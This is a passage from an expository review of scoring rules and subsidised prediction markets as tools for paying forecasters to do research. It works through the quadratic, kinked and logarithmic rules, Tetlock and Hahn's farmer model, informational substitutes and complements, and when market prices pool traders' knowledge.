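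The kinked rule's advantage over the quadratic rule grows as the evidence gets weaker. A report that moves the forecaster's estimate up or down from 50% by *d* is worth *dB* under the kinked rule and *d*²*A* under the quadratic one. If *d* is one percentage point and the report costs $10, *B* must be $1,000 and *A* must be $100,000.

These results depend on the kink being at the forecaster's starting probability. In the table, that probability varies while the report stays the same, right 80% of the time. The middle columns show the acquisition incentive when the sponsor designs the rule for someone starting at 50%. The last column shows the cap that would cover the $1,000 if the sponsor moved the kink to the forecaster's actual starting probability.

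| Starting probability | Incentive, quadratic rule (*A* = $11,111) | Incentive, kink at 50% (*B* = $3,333) | Cap needed with the kink moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $3,333 |
| 60% | $935 | $667 | $4,167 |
| 80% | $471 | $0 | $8,333 |
| 90% | $168 | $0 | $16,667 |

If the forecaster starts at 90%, the report can move them to 97% or 69%. They would name "yes" either way, so a kink at 50% makes the report worthless to them. A kink at 90% fixes this by letting them choose between $16,667 if the answer is no and a ninth of that if it is yes. Someone with no new information values the two bets equally, so any finding is a reason to prefer one of them. The cap still has to be five times as high as for a forecaster who starts at 50%, and it keeps rising as the starting probability nears certainty.

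The quadratic rule works better when the sponsor has misjudged the starting probability. Li and colleagues proved that no single rule chosen without knowing that probability can guarantee more than 32 times the incentive that the quadratic rule guarantees. This bound is loose, but it does mean that a sponsor who knows nothing about the forecaster's prior opinion can't expect another rule to match the kinked rule's savings. A sponsor with a run of similar past questions can estimate the starting probability from them and lose very little incentive.

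The most practical result may be the one about research that bears on several questions at once. Suppose a study costs $1,000 and covers ten yes/no questions, all at 50%, with a 10% chance of settling each. The usual approach splits the stakes evenly and scores every answer, so the incentive is only 5% of the cap, and the cap must be $20,000 to cover the cost of the study. The alternative lets the forecaster do the study and then choose one answer to stake everything on. The study has a 65% chance of settling at least one question, so the incentive is about 33% of the cap, and a cap of roughly $3,070 is enough. The drawback is that the forecaster is properly rewarded for only one of the ten answers.

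### Evidence gathered a piece at a time

The 80% row of that table also describes a forecaster who has already bought one report, with a result of yes, and is considering a second of the same quality from an independent source. The second report would move them to 94% or back to 50%. It is worth nothing to them under a rule with a kink at 50%, so they don't buy it. The quadratic rule makes it worth $471, but a sponsor who wanted both reports would have to raise *A* to about $23,600.

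The sponsor might like to move the kink each time the forecaster's belief changes. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) finds that a contract running over time can't achieve this, because the rule that best rewards effort later is not the best one earlier on. A rule with its kink at an old, low probability may no longer pay enough for research once the forecaster's belief has risen towards 50%, even though that forecaster would be easier to motivate with a new rule.

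*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) studies research that comes in many small pieces. A forecaster has to give the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. At the start, every bias is equally likely. Today the forecaster can flip the coin at a cost of *c* per flip, deciding after each flip whether to continue. The coin represents problems such as predicting which of two advertisements a user will click, where each flip corresponds to paying one more person a small amount to choose between them.

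After *n* flips, the value of one more is roughly

*p*(1 − *p*) × *G*″(*p*) / (2*n*²)

where *G*″(*p*) is the curvature of *G* at the forecaster's current belief. The forecaster stops once this falls below *c*. With a quadratic rule, *A* = $10,000, flips at $1 each and a coin that is close to fair, they stop after about 50 flips, when their typical error is about 7 percentage points.

So a payment of up to $10,000 buys about $50 worth of research. Doubling the number of flips takes four times the stakes, and halving the error takes four times the flips. To halve the error to 3.5 points, the sponsor must therefore raise the stakes sixteenfold, to $160,000. Precision is expensive because each flip adds less than the one before, and the stakes must be high enough to make even the last flip worth its dollar to the forecaster.

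Neyman and colleagues also found the rule that leaves the smallest average error for a given average payment. Its curve bends everywhere, but most sharply near 0% and 100%, where an extra flip shifts the forecaster's belief least. The familiar rules come close, with the logarithmic rule, on which Hanson built his market, leaving about 3% more error than the best rule and the quadratic rule about 10% more. These figures hold exactly only as the cost of a flip approaches zero, but simulations with more expensive flips gave a similar ranking.

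The choice of rule thus matters much less here than in Li and colleagues' model, where the quadratic rule can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor. When flips are cheap, a forecaster learns nearly everything under any reasonable rule, and the rules differ only in their effect on the last few flips. But if the research must be done all at once or not at all, a badly chosen rule can mean that nobody does it. The laboratory deciding whether to measure the neutrino faces this all-or-nothing choice, as does anyone deciding whether to commission a poll.

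### When the sponsor doesn't know what research costs

So far the sponsor has known that the report costs $1,000. *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband 1989) drops that assumption. In its model, a forecaster can make an estimate more precise at a constant cost per unit of precision, but the sponsor can't check the cost or the precision. The sponsor wants to minimise its payment to the forecaster plus its losses from acting on a poor forecast. It can offer a menu of contracts, so that forecasters with different costs choose different contracts, or it can make forecasters compete. Osband found that the menu tends to be worth much less than the competition.

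Osband's contracts assume that the forecaster has enough money to bear large losses, an assumption Köhler (2004) states explicitly in *Optimal Incentive Contracts for Experts*. A sponsor who knows such a forecaster's costs should sell them the whole project for a lump sum. The forecaster then keeps whatever the decision earns, and so does exactly as much research as the decision warrants. If the sponsor doesn't know the costs, they should sell only a share, because a price low enough for a high-cost forecaster to accept would give a low-cost one a large profit.

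Köhler then looked at forecasters who can't pay anything. If each unit of precision costs the same, the sponsor pays twice what the research costs, and therefore buys less of it than a sponsor who could watch the work. Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, the expert's survey points to 4%, and the sensible forecast that combines the two is 3%. The best contract pays only if inflation comes out very close to 4%, because paying for a hit at 3% would give the expert less reason to improve the survey. Sponsors commonly pay experts when their recommendations prove right. Köhler argues that this makes sense when the sponsor is very unsure about the expert's costs, because a recommendation also reveals how much the expert trusts the survey.

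A sponsor who will ask many similar questions can learn the right scoring rule by trial and error. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification in Online Principal-Agent Information Acquisition* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2025) models this as a series of rounds. In each round, the sponsor announces a scoring rule, the forecaster picks one of several research methods and states a probability, and the outcome then determines the payment. The sponsor never sees what each method costs and doesn't initially know how informative it is, but does see which method the forecaster picked. Seeing the forecaster's choice is realistic for something like an online survey, which the sponsor can insist on hosting.

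The algorithm tries different payment rules, records which research method the forecaster chooses under each, and uses those choices to narrow down the differences in cost between methods. Halving the profit the sponsor might miss by settling on an imperfect rule takes about four times as many rounds, compared with eight times as many for an earlier algorithm. Doubling the number of research methods multiplies the bound on rounds by at most four, compared with 64 before.

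These are large improvements, but the approach only suits questions that recur and settle quickly, such as weekly sales. It also assumes that the forecaster treats each round separately. A forecaster who realised that the sponsor was learning from their choices could turn down profitable research for a while to make their research seem more expensive.

*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) shows that a researcher who knows neither people's costs nor their sources of information can use bets to learn the average value a population would put on a product, but not how many people would buy it at a given price.

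### Forecasters who dislike risk

The calculations above assume that the forecaster values a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 equally. A forecaster who prefers the sure $1,000 will misreport their beliefs under the quadratic rule, because the payment depends on the outcome for every forecast except 50%. A sufficiently cautious forecaster who believes the probability is 75% will say 50%, so the rule fails both to elicit honest forecasts and to pay for research.

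In November 2026, Liu and Saona worked out the best payment rule when both sides know how much the forecaster dislikes risk. They assumed a standard form of risk aversion, in which the forecaster's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how rich they are. For a yes/no question, the best rule still offers just two bets, one for each side of the starting probability. The size of the payments depends on the forecaster's risk aversion as well as on the starting probability, but still not on the quality of the evidence.

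At 50%, the rule still pays *B* for the right side and nothing for the wrong one. With *B* = $3,333, their formula implies that a mildly cautious forecaster, who would accept $1,266 in place of an even chance of $3,333, values the $1,000 report at $1,082. That is more than the $1,000 it is worth to someone indifferent to risk, because guessing without the report is also a gamble and the report makes it safer. A very cautious forecaster, who would accept $458 for the same even chance, values the report at only about $600 and won't buy it.

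The sponsor usually doesn't know how risk-averse the forecaster is. Liu and Saona proved that only two kinds of payment rule keep every risk-averse forecaster of this kind honest. One kind ignores the forecast, and the other essentially pays a higher amount if the outcome the forecaster called likelier happens and a lower amount if it doesn't. No schedule of fixed payments can therefore get an exact probability from all of these forecasters.

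A lottery can keep a forecaster honest however much they dislike risk. The sponsor offers a single prize and uses the scoring rule to set the chance of winning it, so a forecast that would have earned 96% of *A* earns a 96% chance of the prize instead. The forecaster wants the best chance of winning, and an honest forecast provides it. But a cautious forecaster may still not buy the research. With a prize of $11,111, the $1,000 report raises the chance of winning from 75% to 84%, and they may well decide that nine percentage points are not worth $1,000.

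## How a subsidised market turns money into research

A subsidised market lets anyone who can move the price closer to the truth profit from doing so, so the sponsor doesn't need to know in advance which forecaster to pay. The sponsor takes the losing side of the bets, which gives informed traders someone to bet against even when the no-trade theorem implies that nobody else would.

### The logarithmic rule, contract by contract

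Traders don't need to know the formula for Hanson's logarithmic rule, which pays *b* ln(*q*/*p*) for moving the probability of what happens from *p* to *q*. What they see is a computer program that sells contracts and raises the price as people buy. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, showed that the two descriptions are equivalent. If a yes/no market opens at 50 cents and traders have bought *n* more yes contracts than no contracts, a yes contract costs

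price = 1 / (1 + e^(−*n*/*b*))

The larger *b* is, the more contracts it takes to move the price. Suppose *b* is $5,190 and a trader has bought the $1,000 report, which is right 80% of the time and has come back "yes".

1. The trader buys until the price reaches 80 cents, which takes 7,195 contracts.
2. The first contract costs 50 cents and the last costs 80. Together they cost $4,756, or about 66 cents each.
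3. If the answer is yes, the contracts pay $7,195, for a profit of $2,439. This equals *b* ln(0.8/0.5).
4. If the answer is no, the trader loses the $4,756, which is what *b* ln(0.2/0.5) comes to.

The average profit is 0.8 × $2,439 − 0.2 × $4,756 = $1,000, just enough to cover the cost of the report. If the report is "no", buying "no" contracts gives the same figures.

### What the sponsor can lose

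The sponsor pays *b* ln(final probability / starting probability) in total, using the probabilities of the outcome that occurred. The final probability can't exceed 1, so the sponsor's loss can't exceed

*b* ln(1 / starting probability)

For a yes/no question that starts at 50%, the limit is *b* ln 2, or about $3,600 when *b* is $5,190. With ten equally likely outcomes, it is *b* ln 10, a little over three times as much.

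In the example, the sponsor expects to lose only the $1,000 that the trader expects to gain, provided trading stops before the answer gets out. If the market stays open, the first person to read the news can push the price to nearly 100% and take whatever is left of the subsidy. The sponsor then loses about $3,600 every time, and on average $2,600 of that goes to people with a fast news feed.

### What a signal earns

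The trader's expected profit depends on how much uncertainty the report removes. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes/no question is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

It is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.693 at 50%. The unit is the nat. (One bit, the unit more familiar from computing, is 0.693 nats.)

A trader whose belief has moved from *p* to *q* expects to earn

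*b* × [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

The possible values of *q* average out to *p*, so averaging the formula over them leaves

expected profit = *b* × [*H*(*p*) − average *H*(*q*)]

The part in brackets is the information that the signal carries. In *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) prove more generally that a trader expects to earn *b* times the information the signal adds to the trading history.

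The $1,000 report cuts the entropy from 0.693 to 0.500, so it carries 0.193 nats. The subsidy must satisfy 0.193 × *b* ≥ $1,000, which is where the $5,190 comes from. A report that is right four times out of five may sound as if it nearly settles the question, but it removes only 28% of the uncertainty. Weaker reports remove far less, and the sponsor has to offer far more to get someone to buy them:

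| Accuracy of a $1,000 report | Information (nats) | *b* needed | Sponsor's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | $49,660 | $34,420 |
| 80% | 0.193 | $5,190 | $3,600 |
| 90% | 0.368 | $2,720 | $1,880 |
| 100% | 0.693 | $1,440 | $1,000 |

All four figures for *b* assume that the market opens at 50%. If it opens at 90%, the report that is right 80% of the time provides only 0.073 nats of information, so *b* must be about $13,760, and the sponsor could lose $31,700 if the answer turns out to be no.

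Now suppose the sponsor lowers *b* to $5,000. The report would bring in $964 but costs $1,000, so nobody buys it. A 4% cut in the subsidy therefore leaves the sponsor with no research. If this is the only report on sale, raising *b* above $5,190 doesn't produce more research, because the trader buys the same report and keeps the extra money.

When research can be done in small pieces, cutting the subsidy reduces it gradually. In Neyman and colleagues' coin-flipping example, under the logarithmic rule, one more flip after *n* flips is worth roughly *b*/(2*n*²). If *b* is $5,190 and each flip costs $1, the forecaster stops after about 50 flips. Cutting *b* to $1,000 only reduces this to about 20.

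Even when the signals for sale are small, a market can change abruptly, as with the stuck prices in Galanis and Mikhalishchev's model. One purchase can free a stuck price, because the other traders learn from the price change. In a poll of the same traders, the average answer would improve only gradually as signals got cheaper. A price stays stuck only while no signal is worth its cost to any trader, so raising the stakes has the same effect as cutting the cost.

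All of this assumes that the trader can afford to lose $4,756. Fortnow and Sami (2012), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, point out that a trader with a limited budget moves the price only part of the way to their belief. Someone with $2,000 left to bet after paying for the report would stop at 66 cents. They would expect to make about $750, so they wouldn't buy the report. The sponsor could make the report worth buying by raising *b* to about $14,000, but then the trader's $2,000 would move the price only to 57 cents, which would greatly understate the strength of their evidence.

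### A farmer who runs a market at a loss

So far the sponsor has simply picked the size of the subsidy. How large it should be depends on what the forecast is worth. In *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers*, Tetlock and Hahn (2007) worked this out for a farmer who must decide how much effort to put into planting before she knows how much rain will fall.

Let *y* be the rainfall and *x* the planting effort, each measured as a difference from its usual level. The farmer's profit from the crop is 2*xy* − *x*², so she does best by setting *x* equal to her forecast of *y*. Her expected profit is then the reduction in the variance of her forecast error, so a forecast that removes half of the variance is worth half as much to her as a perfect one.

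Several local weather experts can investigate the rainfall, and their errors are independent. Each expert chooses a precision *v* between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect), at a cost proportional to *v*². The farmer opens a market in contracts that pay in proportion to the rainfall. The experts send in their orders without knowing the price. Whoever runs the market sees only the total and sets one price for everybody.

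A competitive market maker, who has to break even, would refuse to run this market. Only the experts have a reason to trade, so buy orders come from people with evidence of rain and sell orders from people with evidence of drought. The market maker could reduce the losses by making the price respond more sharply to orders, but could never make a profit. The experts know the market maker would refuse, so they don't investigate.

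The farmer is willing to lose money because she learns from the orders how much to plant. But if she moved the price all the way to the value the orders implied, the experts would pay exactly what the contracts were worth and earn nothing. So she moves it only part of the way, and exactly half way when there is a single expert. If that expert's evidence indicates 4 centimetres of extra rain, the price rises by 2. The farmer knows her own rule, so she doubles the rise and plants for 4. With more experts, she multiplies the price movement by a number between one and two.

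Under Hanson's rule, the trader buys the early contracts at lower prices, so she can profit even if she moves the price all the way to her own estimate. The farmer charges one price for the whole order, so the trader profits only if that price stays below her estimate. After a rise, the farmer's price therefore tends to underestimate the rain, which would mislead anyone who used it as a forecast.

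How much she spends depends on three things:

- **Uncertainty about the rain.** When it is greater, she pays a larger subsidy, each expert investigates more, and the price tells her more.
- **The cost of research.** When it is higher, each expert investigates less and the price tells her less. The subsidy may go up or down, because she buys less precision but pays more for it.
- **The number of experts.** When there are more of them, each investigates less. The total subsidy and the quality of the forecast can each move in either direction.

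### Why the farmer buys too little research

Her losses in the market are exactly twice what the experts spend on research, and the experts keep the difference as profit. She therefore acts as if research cost twice as much as it does, and buys too little of it.

Suppose a perfect forecast would be worth $10,000 to the farmer and would cost an expert $5,000 to produce. Under the equations, a farmer with one expert buys a forecast half as precise. It raises the farmer's crop profit by $5,000 and costs the expert $1,250 to produce, and the farmer loses $2,500 in the market. The net gain to society is $3,750. A perfect forecast would have raised that gain to $5,000, but the farmer would have had to lose $10,000 in the market to get it.

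The table gives the results for larger numbers of experts. The last column compares each expert's precision with the level that would be best for society.

| Experts | Value of the forecast to the farmer | Her loss in the market | Precision, as a share of the social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $2,500 | 50% |
| 2 | $4,582 | $1,766 | 64% |
| 10 | $5,718 | $1,388 | 72% |
| 100 | $7,599 | $941 | 76% |

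As the number of experts grows without limit, the share approaches 2^(−1/3), or 79.4%. Tetlock and Hahn emphasise this figure, but with many experts the loss to society is smaller than it suggests. Each expert's research still falls short, yet the combined forecast becomes nearly perfect. The farmer's choice wastes a quarter of the possible gain to society with one expert, but only about 2% with a hundred.

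Tetlock and Hahn attribute the shortfall to market power. Each expert knows that a large order will move the price against them, so they trade less, and the farmer has to pay more as a result. The size of the shortfall also depends on how the cost of research is assumed to rise with precision. If it rose with the cube of precision instead of the square, by the same algebra the farmer would pay three times the research cost, and the limit would be 76%.

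Other assumptions matter more to a real sponsor. One is that the farmer keeps the whole benefit of a better harvest. If her customers gained too, she would ignore their share and the shortfall would be larger. She also knows how uncertain the rain is and what research costs, nobody in the market minds risk, and the experts don't care how much she plants. Another assumption is that the experts can't make their orders depend on the price. Tetlock and Hahn acknowledge that the equilibrium would change if the experts could. Anyone who can see an underreacting price and trade at it can profit, so a farmer trading over several rounds would have to update her price after every order.

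In a second version of the model, one trader, such as a fertiliser seller, has a stake in the farmer's planting decision. The seller trades to move the price and so influence the farmer, and on average loses money to the expert. These losses partly replace the farmer's subsidy. She adds her own only when the seller's stake is small relative to the expert's advantage, and her subsidy helps most when there is hardly any other trading.

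She doesn't have to run the market herself, either. Tetlock and Hahn prove that she gets the same research if she leaves the market to a competitive market maker and acts as a noise trader, placing buy or sell orders of random size. The experts profit from these orders, and because she knows what they were, she can subtract their effect from the price. She can then keep the corrected forecast to herself or publish her orders so that everyone can make the same correction.

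### Where to put the subsidy

A real sponsor can spend the money in several ways, some of which reward activity that has nothing to do with research. Rewarding people for each trade is the easiest to abuse, because they can trade back and forth between two accounts and collect the reward without learning anything. A contributor to the forum discussion *Question for prediction market people* suggests a cash prize for the most profitable trader, but a trader who is behind could then win only by making long-shot bets, whatever they believe.

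A market maker that follows Hanson's rule avoids both problems. Trading back and forth earns nothing because the scores cancel, and a trader who makes a bad bet loses money to the sponsor. Because the rule is simple and published, traders can see that there is a subsidy. A more sophisticated market maker might lose less, but traders would find it harder to tell whether they could make money.

A sponsor could also open the market at a price that everyone knows is wrong. Suppose the sponsor thinks the probability is 50% but starts the market at 20%. With *b* at $5,190, the first trader expects to make $1,158 just by correcting the price. That may attract attention, but it doesn't encourage research, because the trader can make the $1,158 without buying the report, and the report still adds only $1,000 to the expected profit. Hanson shows that a sponsor minimises the expected cost by starting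 at their honest estimate.

The sponsor can also change *b* over time. *Futarchy* is Hanson's name for letting markets guide decisions, and the blog post *Futarchy Liquidity Details* proposes that the subsidy in such markets should start near zero and rise steadily. The first traders then earn very little for correcting a careless opening price. The rise also helps a sponsor who doesn't know what the research costs. Suppose one firm can produce the report for $1,000 and another for $1,200. The cheaper firm could break even once *b* reached $5,190. It would rather wait for a larger subsidy, but its rival could break even at about $6,230, so it trades just before then. The sponsor pays about $1,200 without knowing either firm's costs. If only one firm can do the work, it waits until the subsidy peaks. The post therefore recommends that a sponsor who is the only buyer offer less than the information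 is worth to them and accept that they will sometimes get none.

Even small fees or delays can make research unprofitable when the subsidy barely covers its cost. A fee of one cent per contract would cost a trader who buys 7,195 contracts $72, enough to make the report unprofitable. Slow settlement can cost more. If the trader could have earned 4% a year on the $4,756 elsewhere, tying it up for five years costs about $1,030, which is more than the expected profit. A sponsor may therefore get more research by abolishing fees, writing clear rules and paying winners promptly than by raising *b*.

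Manifold is a forecasting site where people trade with a play currency called mana. It once added 20 mana to a yes/no market's pool for each new trader, up to a hundred traders, according to Manifold's *Does a market’s liquidity increase as more people trade?* This sent the most mana to questions that were already popular, whereas Tetlock and Hahn found that subsidies do most good where there is little other trading. Users could also add their own subsidies. According to Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?*, some made their profit record look better by subsidising a market, placing a bet, and then withdrawing the subsidy. Manifold responded by banning withdrawals and by adding each subsidy slowly, at random moments.

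In *Question for prediction market people*, a member of Manifold's team reported that a subsidy didn't increase activity unless it made the market one of the best trading opportunities on the site, and that paying to have a question shown to more people worked much better.

This fits the theory better than it may seem to. A trader who could make $500 from an afternoon's work on another market will buy the $1,000 report only if it brings in at least $1,500, which raises the necessary *b* to about $7,780. A subsidy below that level has no effect, and neither does a larger one that no suitable trader notices. Trading activity is also a poor measure of the research a sponsor is trying to buy, because the trader with the $1,000 report brings its evidence into the price with one large order and then leaves.

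## When researchers help or undercut one another

Suppose a second laboratory now offers a report that, like the first, costs $1,000 and is right 80% of the time. The two laboratories work separately, so a mistake in one report doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely. The sponsor has set *b* at $5,190, just enough to get someone to buy the first report.

Suppose the first report comes back "yes" and moves the price from 50% to 80%. If the second is also "yes", which happens 68% of the time, the price rises to 94%. If it is "no", the price falls back to 50%. On average the second report removes 0.126 nats of uncertainty, compared with 0.193 for the first. Trading on it would bring in $656, less than the $1,000 it costs, so nobody buys it. To get both reports, the sponsor has to raise *b* to about $7,910, and whoever buys the first one then earns $1,524 from trading on it.

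### Substitutes and complements

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, turned this kind of interaction into a definition. Let *V*(*A*) be the payment that a forecaster expects after seeing the signal *A*. Seeing *B* as well adds *V*(*A*, *B*) − *V*(*A*). The two signals are informational substitutes if

*V*(*A*, *B*) − *V*(*A*) ≤ *V*(*B*) − *V*(nothing)

so that *B* is worth no more to someone who knows *A* than to someone who knows nothing. They are complements if the inequality runs the other way. For a commuter wondering about rain, a barometer and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and neither number alone shows that.

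This version compares only whole signals, which is too weak for markets, because a trader can reveal part of what they know and withhold the rest. Chen and Waggoner's strong version therefore requires the inequality to hold even when the forecaster has seen only part of *A*, or a noisy copy of it. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives an example of why this matters. Ann and Ben each hold a private digit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the digits differ. Both also see the same coin toss. The digits match 90% of the time after heads and differ 90% of the time after tails.

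Learning everything Ann knows moves a forecaster from 50% to either 10% or 90%, and then learning everything Ben knows reveals the answer. With *b* at $5,190, the first step is worth $1,910 and the second $1,690, so the signals look like substitutes. But the $1,910 comes entirely from the coin. Once the price reflects the coin, neither Ann nor Ben has a reason to move the price based on a private digit, so they agree on 10% or 90% even though together they know the answer.

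The payment rule also affects whether two signals are substitutes. The table gives the value of each of the two 80% reports, using the stakes from earlier sections (*b* = $5,190 for the logarithmic rule and *A* = $11,111 for the quadratic one).

| Starting probability | Logarithmic: first report | Logarithmic: second report | Quadratic: first report | Quadratic: second report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
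| 50% | $1,000 | $656 | $1,000 | $471 |
| 90% | $377 | $307 | $168 | $211 |

Under the quadratic rule, a second report is worth more than the first if the question starts at 90%. One "no" lowers the forecast only to 69%, but a second lowers it to 36%, and the rule pays for the square of the change. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) gives a more extreme case, in which the event has a 2% chance, the reports are again 80% accurate, and the third report earns the most. A trader who expects to be first would rather wait for two others to report.

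The logarithmic rule avoids this problem. Chen and Waggoner prove that signals are always strong substitutes under this rule if they are independent once the outcome is known, as the two laboratories' reports are. Signals that are independent before the outcome is known are complements under both rules. The laboratories' reports aren't independent in this sense, because they agree 68% of the time rather than the 50% expected of independent reports.

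### The rush to be first

Suppose Ann and Ben already have one of the two reports each, and Ann can trade both before and after Ben. If she trades on her report straight away, she expects to make $1,000. If she waits, she expects to make $656 and Ben expects to make the $1,000, so she trades straight away.

Chen and Waggoner proved that this holds much more widely. If the traders' signals are strict, strong substitutes (strict means that the value actually falls), then in every equilibrium each trader reveals everything before the next one arrives. If the signals are strict, strong complements, all traders hold back as long as they can, and the one whose last chance to trade comes soonest has to go first. Both results assume that everyone can work out from the price exactly what a trader has seen.

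Substitutes therefore help a sponsor who only wants to pool knowledge, but they make additional research more expensive. Suppose that many laboratories sell independent 80% reports for $1,000 and that each trader buys at most one. Traders keep buying as long as the next report is worth its price. After two conflicting reports, the market is back at 50%, and the next report is worth as much as the very first. When the reports agree, the value of another drops quickly:

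| *b* | Price at which research stops | Reports bought, on average | Sponsor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,190 | 80% or 20% | 1 | $1,000 |
| $7,910 | 94% or 6% | 2.9 | $3,710 |
| $22,130 | 98.5% or 1.5% | 4.8 | $13,580 |

Between the first row and the last, the amount of research rises less than fivefold, while the sponsor's cost rises almost fourteenfold. The difference goes to the traders who buy early reports, because the subsidy has to be large enough to make the last report worth buying.

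These figures assume that the reports make independent mistakes. A second report that makes the same mistakes as the first is worth nothing once the price reflects the first. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten AI agents trade on 50 questions under the logarithmic rule. If each had erred independently 44% of the time, all ten would have been wrong on about one question in 3,700. But they were often all right or all wrong, and they failed together on hard questions, so ten such traders are worth far fewer than ten independent reports.

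Perfect substitutes also encourage people to race for information that would have arrived anyway. Schoenebeck and colleagues describe "courtsiders", people paid to sit at tennis matches and send out the score a few seconds ahead of the broadcast. Whoever receives the score can trade before the price adjusts, but a forecast that becomes accurate a few seconds sooner is of little use to anyone else.

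Such a race can cost as much as the answer is worth. In one of their models, the chance of finding the answer rises in proportion to spending. Suppose the answer is worth $3,000 to society, the market pays $3,000 to whoever finds it first, and $1,000 of work is certain to find it. One researcher working alone would create a gain of $2,000. If three researchers race, each spends $1,000 for a one-in-three chance of winning, and the gain disappears. Schoenebeck and colleagues propose a market in which everyone who reports truthfully by a deadline can expect the same reward, so nobody gains from being first. They prove that researchers in this market spend the amount that is best for society, even if the sponsor doesn't know what the research costs.

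### Two facts that have to match

When findings are complements, researchers have the opposite problem, and nobody wants to start. Suppose a joint venture will go ahead only if two companies have chosen the same technical standard. There are two standards, and each company is equally likely to have picked either. Ann can find out what the first company chose for $1,000, and Ben can do the same for the second. The market opens at 50%.

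After learning the first company's choice, Ann still thinks a match is 50% likely, since the second company is as likely to match it as not, so she can't earn anything from her finding. Someone who knows her finding and then learns the second company's choice can move the price to 0 or 100%, which pays about $3,600 with *b* at $5,190. So the market offers $3,600 for $2,000 worth of research, but nothing for the first half of it. Even if Ann did the work for free, it wouldn't help Ben, because her finding gives her no reason to move the price, so he can't learn it from the price. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus, and illustrate it with two people who each toss a coin and must predict whether the results match.

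A single trader who could investigate both companies would pay to learn both facts once *b* reached about $2,890. To do the same, two specialists would have to agree in advance to share their findings and the profit.

If the traders learn their facts in the course of their jobs, the problem is that they delay trading. Suppose that each company has a 70% chance of picking the older standard. The first fact is now weak evidence about whether the choices match, and trading on it earns about $360 on average. Trading on the second earns $3,170. Ann and Ben each want the other to trade first, so the price barely changes until one of them runs out of time.

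Changing the payment rule doesn't help. Chen and Waggoner show that two independent facts of this kind, each with the same probability between 25% and 75%, are complements under every rule. Essentially the only signals that are substitutes under every rule are those that duplicate each other. To encourage substitutes, Chen and Waggoner recommend making the payment curve *G* bend most sharply near the starting probability. Li and colleagues put the kink there to pay as little as possible for one report. But a kink at 50% makes a second 80% report worthless, which is a problem for a sponsor who wants one.

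A better remedy is to run a separate market on each company's choice. If each market opened at 50% and *b* were about $1,440, Ann and Ben would each be paid $1,000 for their own fact. Anyone could then combine the two prices to answer the original question. The sponsor could lose at most $1,000 in each market. This only works if the sponsor knows beforehand which facts matter.

### When traders agree on the wrong price

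Delay is bad for a sponsor who needs an answer soon, but traders who wait may still eventually reveal everything they know, depending on the contract. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) identifies which contracts guarantee that they will.

An example from Galanis and Mikhalishchev illustrates the problem. A contract pays between $0 and $3 depending on which of four states the world is in. Ann and Ben can each narrow the possibilities down to two states.

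| State | Chance | Contract pays | Ann knows it is | Ben knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | $0 | 1 or 3 | 1 or 4 |
| 2 | 3/8 | $1 | 2 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 3/8 | $2 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 1/8 | $3 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 4 |

If the state is 1, Ann thinks there is a one-in-four chance of $0 and a three-in-four chance of $2, which averages $1.50. Ben thinks $0 and $3 are equally likely, which also averages $1.50. Both arrive at $1.50 in every state, so neither learns from the other's estimate. The price stays at $1.50, an amount the contract never pays, even though they could work out its exact value by combining what they know.

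Ostrovsky calls a contract separable if, given what each trader can observe, no set of odds over the possible states would lead every trader to expect the same value while the true value is still uncertain. He proved that in every equilibrium, the price of a separable contract ends up at the value implied by everyone's pooled information. Traders may bluff or stall along the way, but if the price settled anywhere else, at least one trader would know something that made correcting it profitable. For any contract that isn't separable, there are odds and an equilibrium in which the price stays wrong.

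Separability can also be tested without searching through all possible odds. A contract is separable if, for every price, each trader's possible observations can be given positive or negative scores whose total is positive whenever the contract is worth more than that price and negative whenever it is worth less. The joint venture, with standards called X and Y, fails this test at a price of 50 cents. The scores for X and X must add up to a positive number, as must those for Y and Y. The scores for X and Y must add up to a negative number, as must those for Y and X. These requirements contradict each other because both pairs of sums add together the same four scores.

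A contract on a company's total sales passes the test if each regional manager knows the figure for one region. So does a yes/no contract on whether total sales exceed a million dollars, because Ostrovsky's result covers any contract whose value never falls as the sum rises. Such questions are common in forecasting, and the case for relying on pooling is strong for them. Pooling may fail when the same fact can make an outcome more or less likely depending on what someone else knows.

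Kong and Schoenebeck show another guarantee, for traders whose signals are independent of one another once the outcome is known. If such traders agree, they would learn little more by pooling their signals. For example, if none of ten traders could alone add more than 0.01 nats of information to the price, all ten together could add at most 0.1 nats.

### One small purchase breaks the deadlock

Traders in Ostrovsky's model can't buy information, and he left open what would happen if they could. Galanis and Mikhalishchev study this question using the same four states.

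Suppose the state is 1, and Ann can buy a test that is always positive in state 1 and positive half the time in the other states. A positive result raises her probability of state 1 from 25% to 40%, so she lowers the price from $1.50 to $1.20. Ben knows the state is 1 or 4. In state 4, Ann would have known it was 2 or 4, learned nothing from the test, and left the price at $1.50. Ben therefore infers from the lower price that the state is 1, and he lowers the price to zero.

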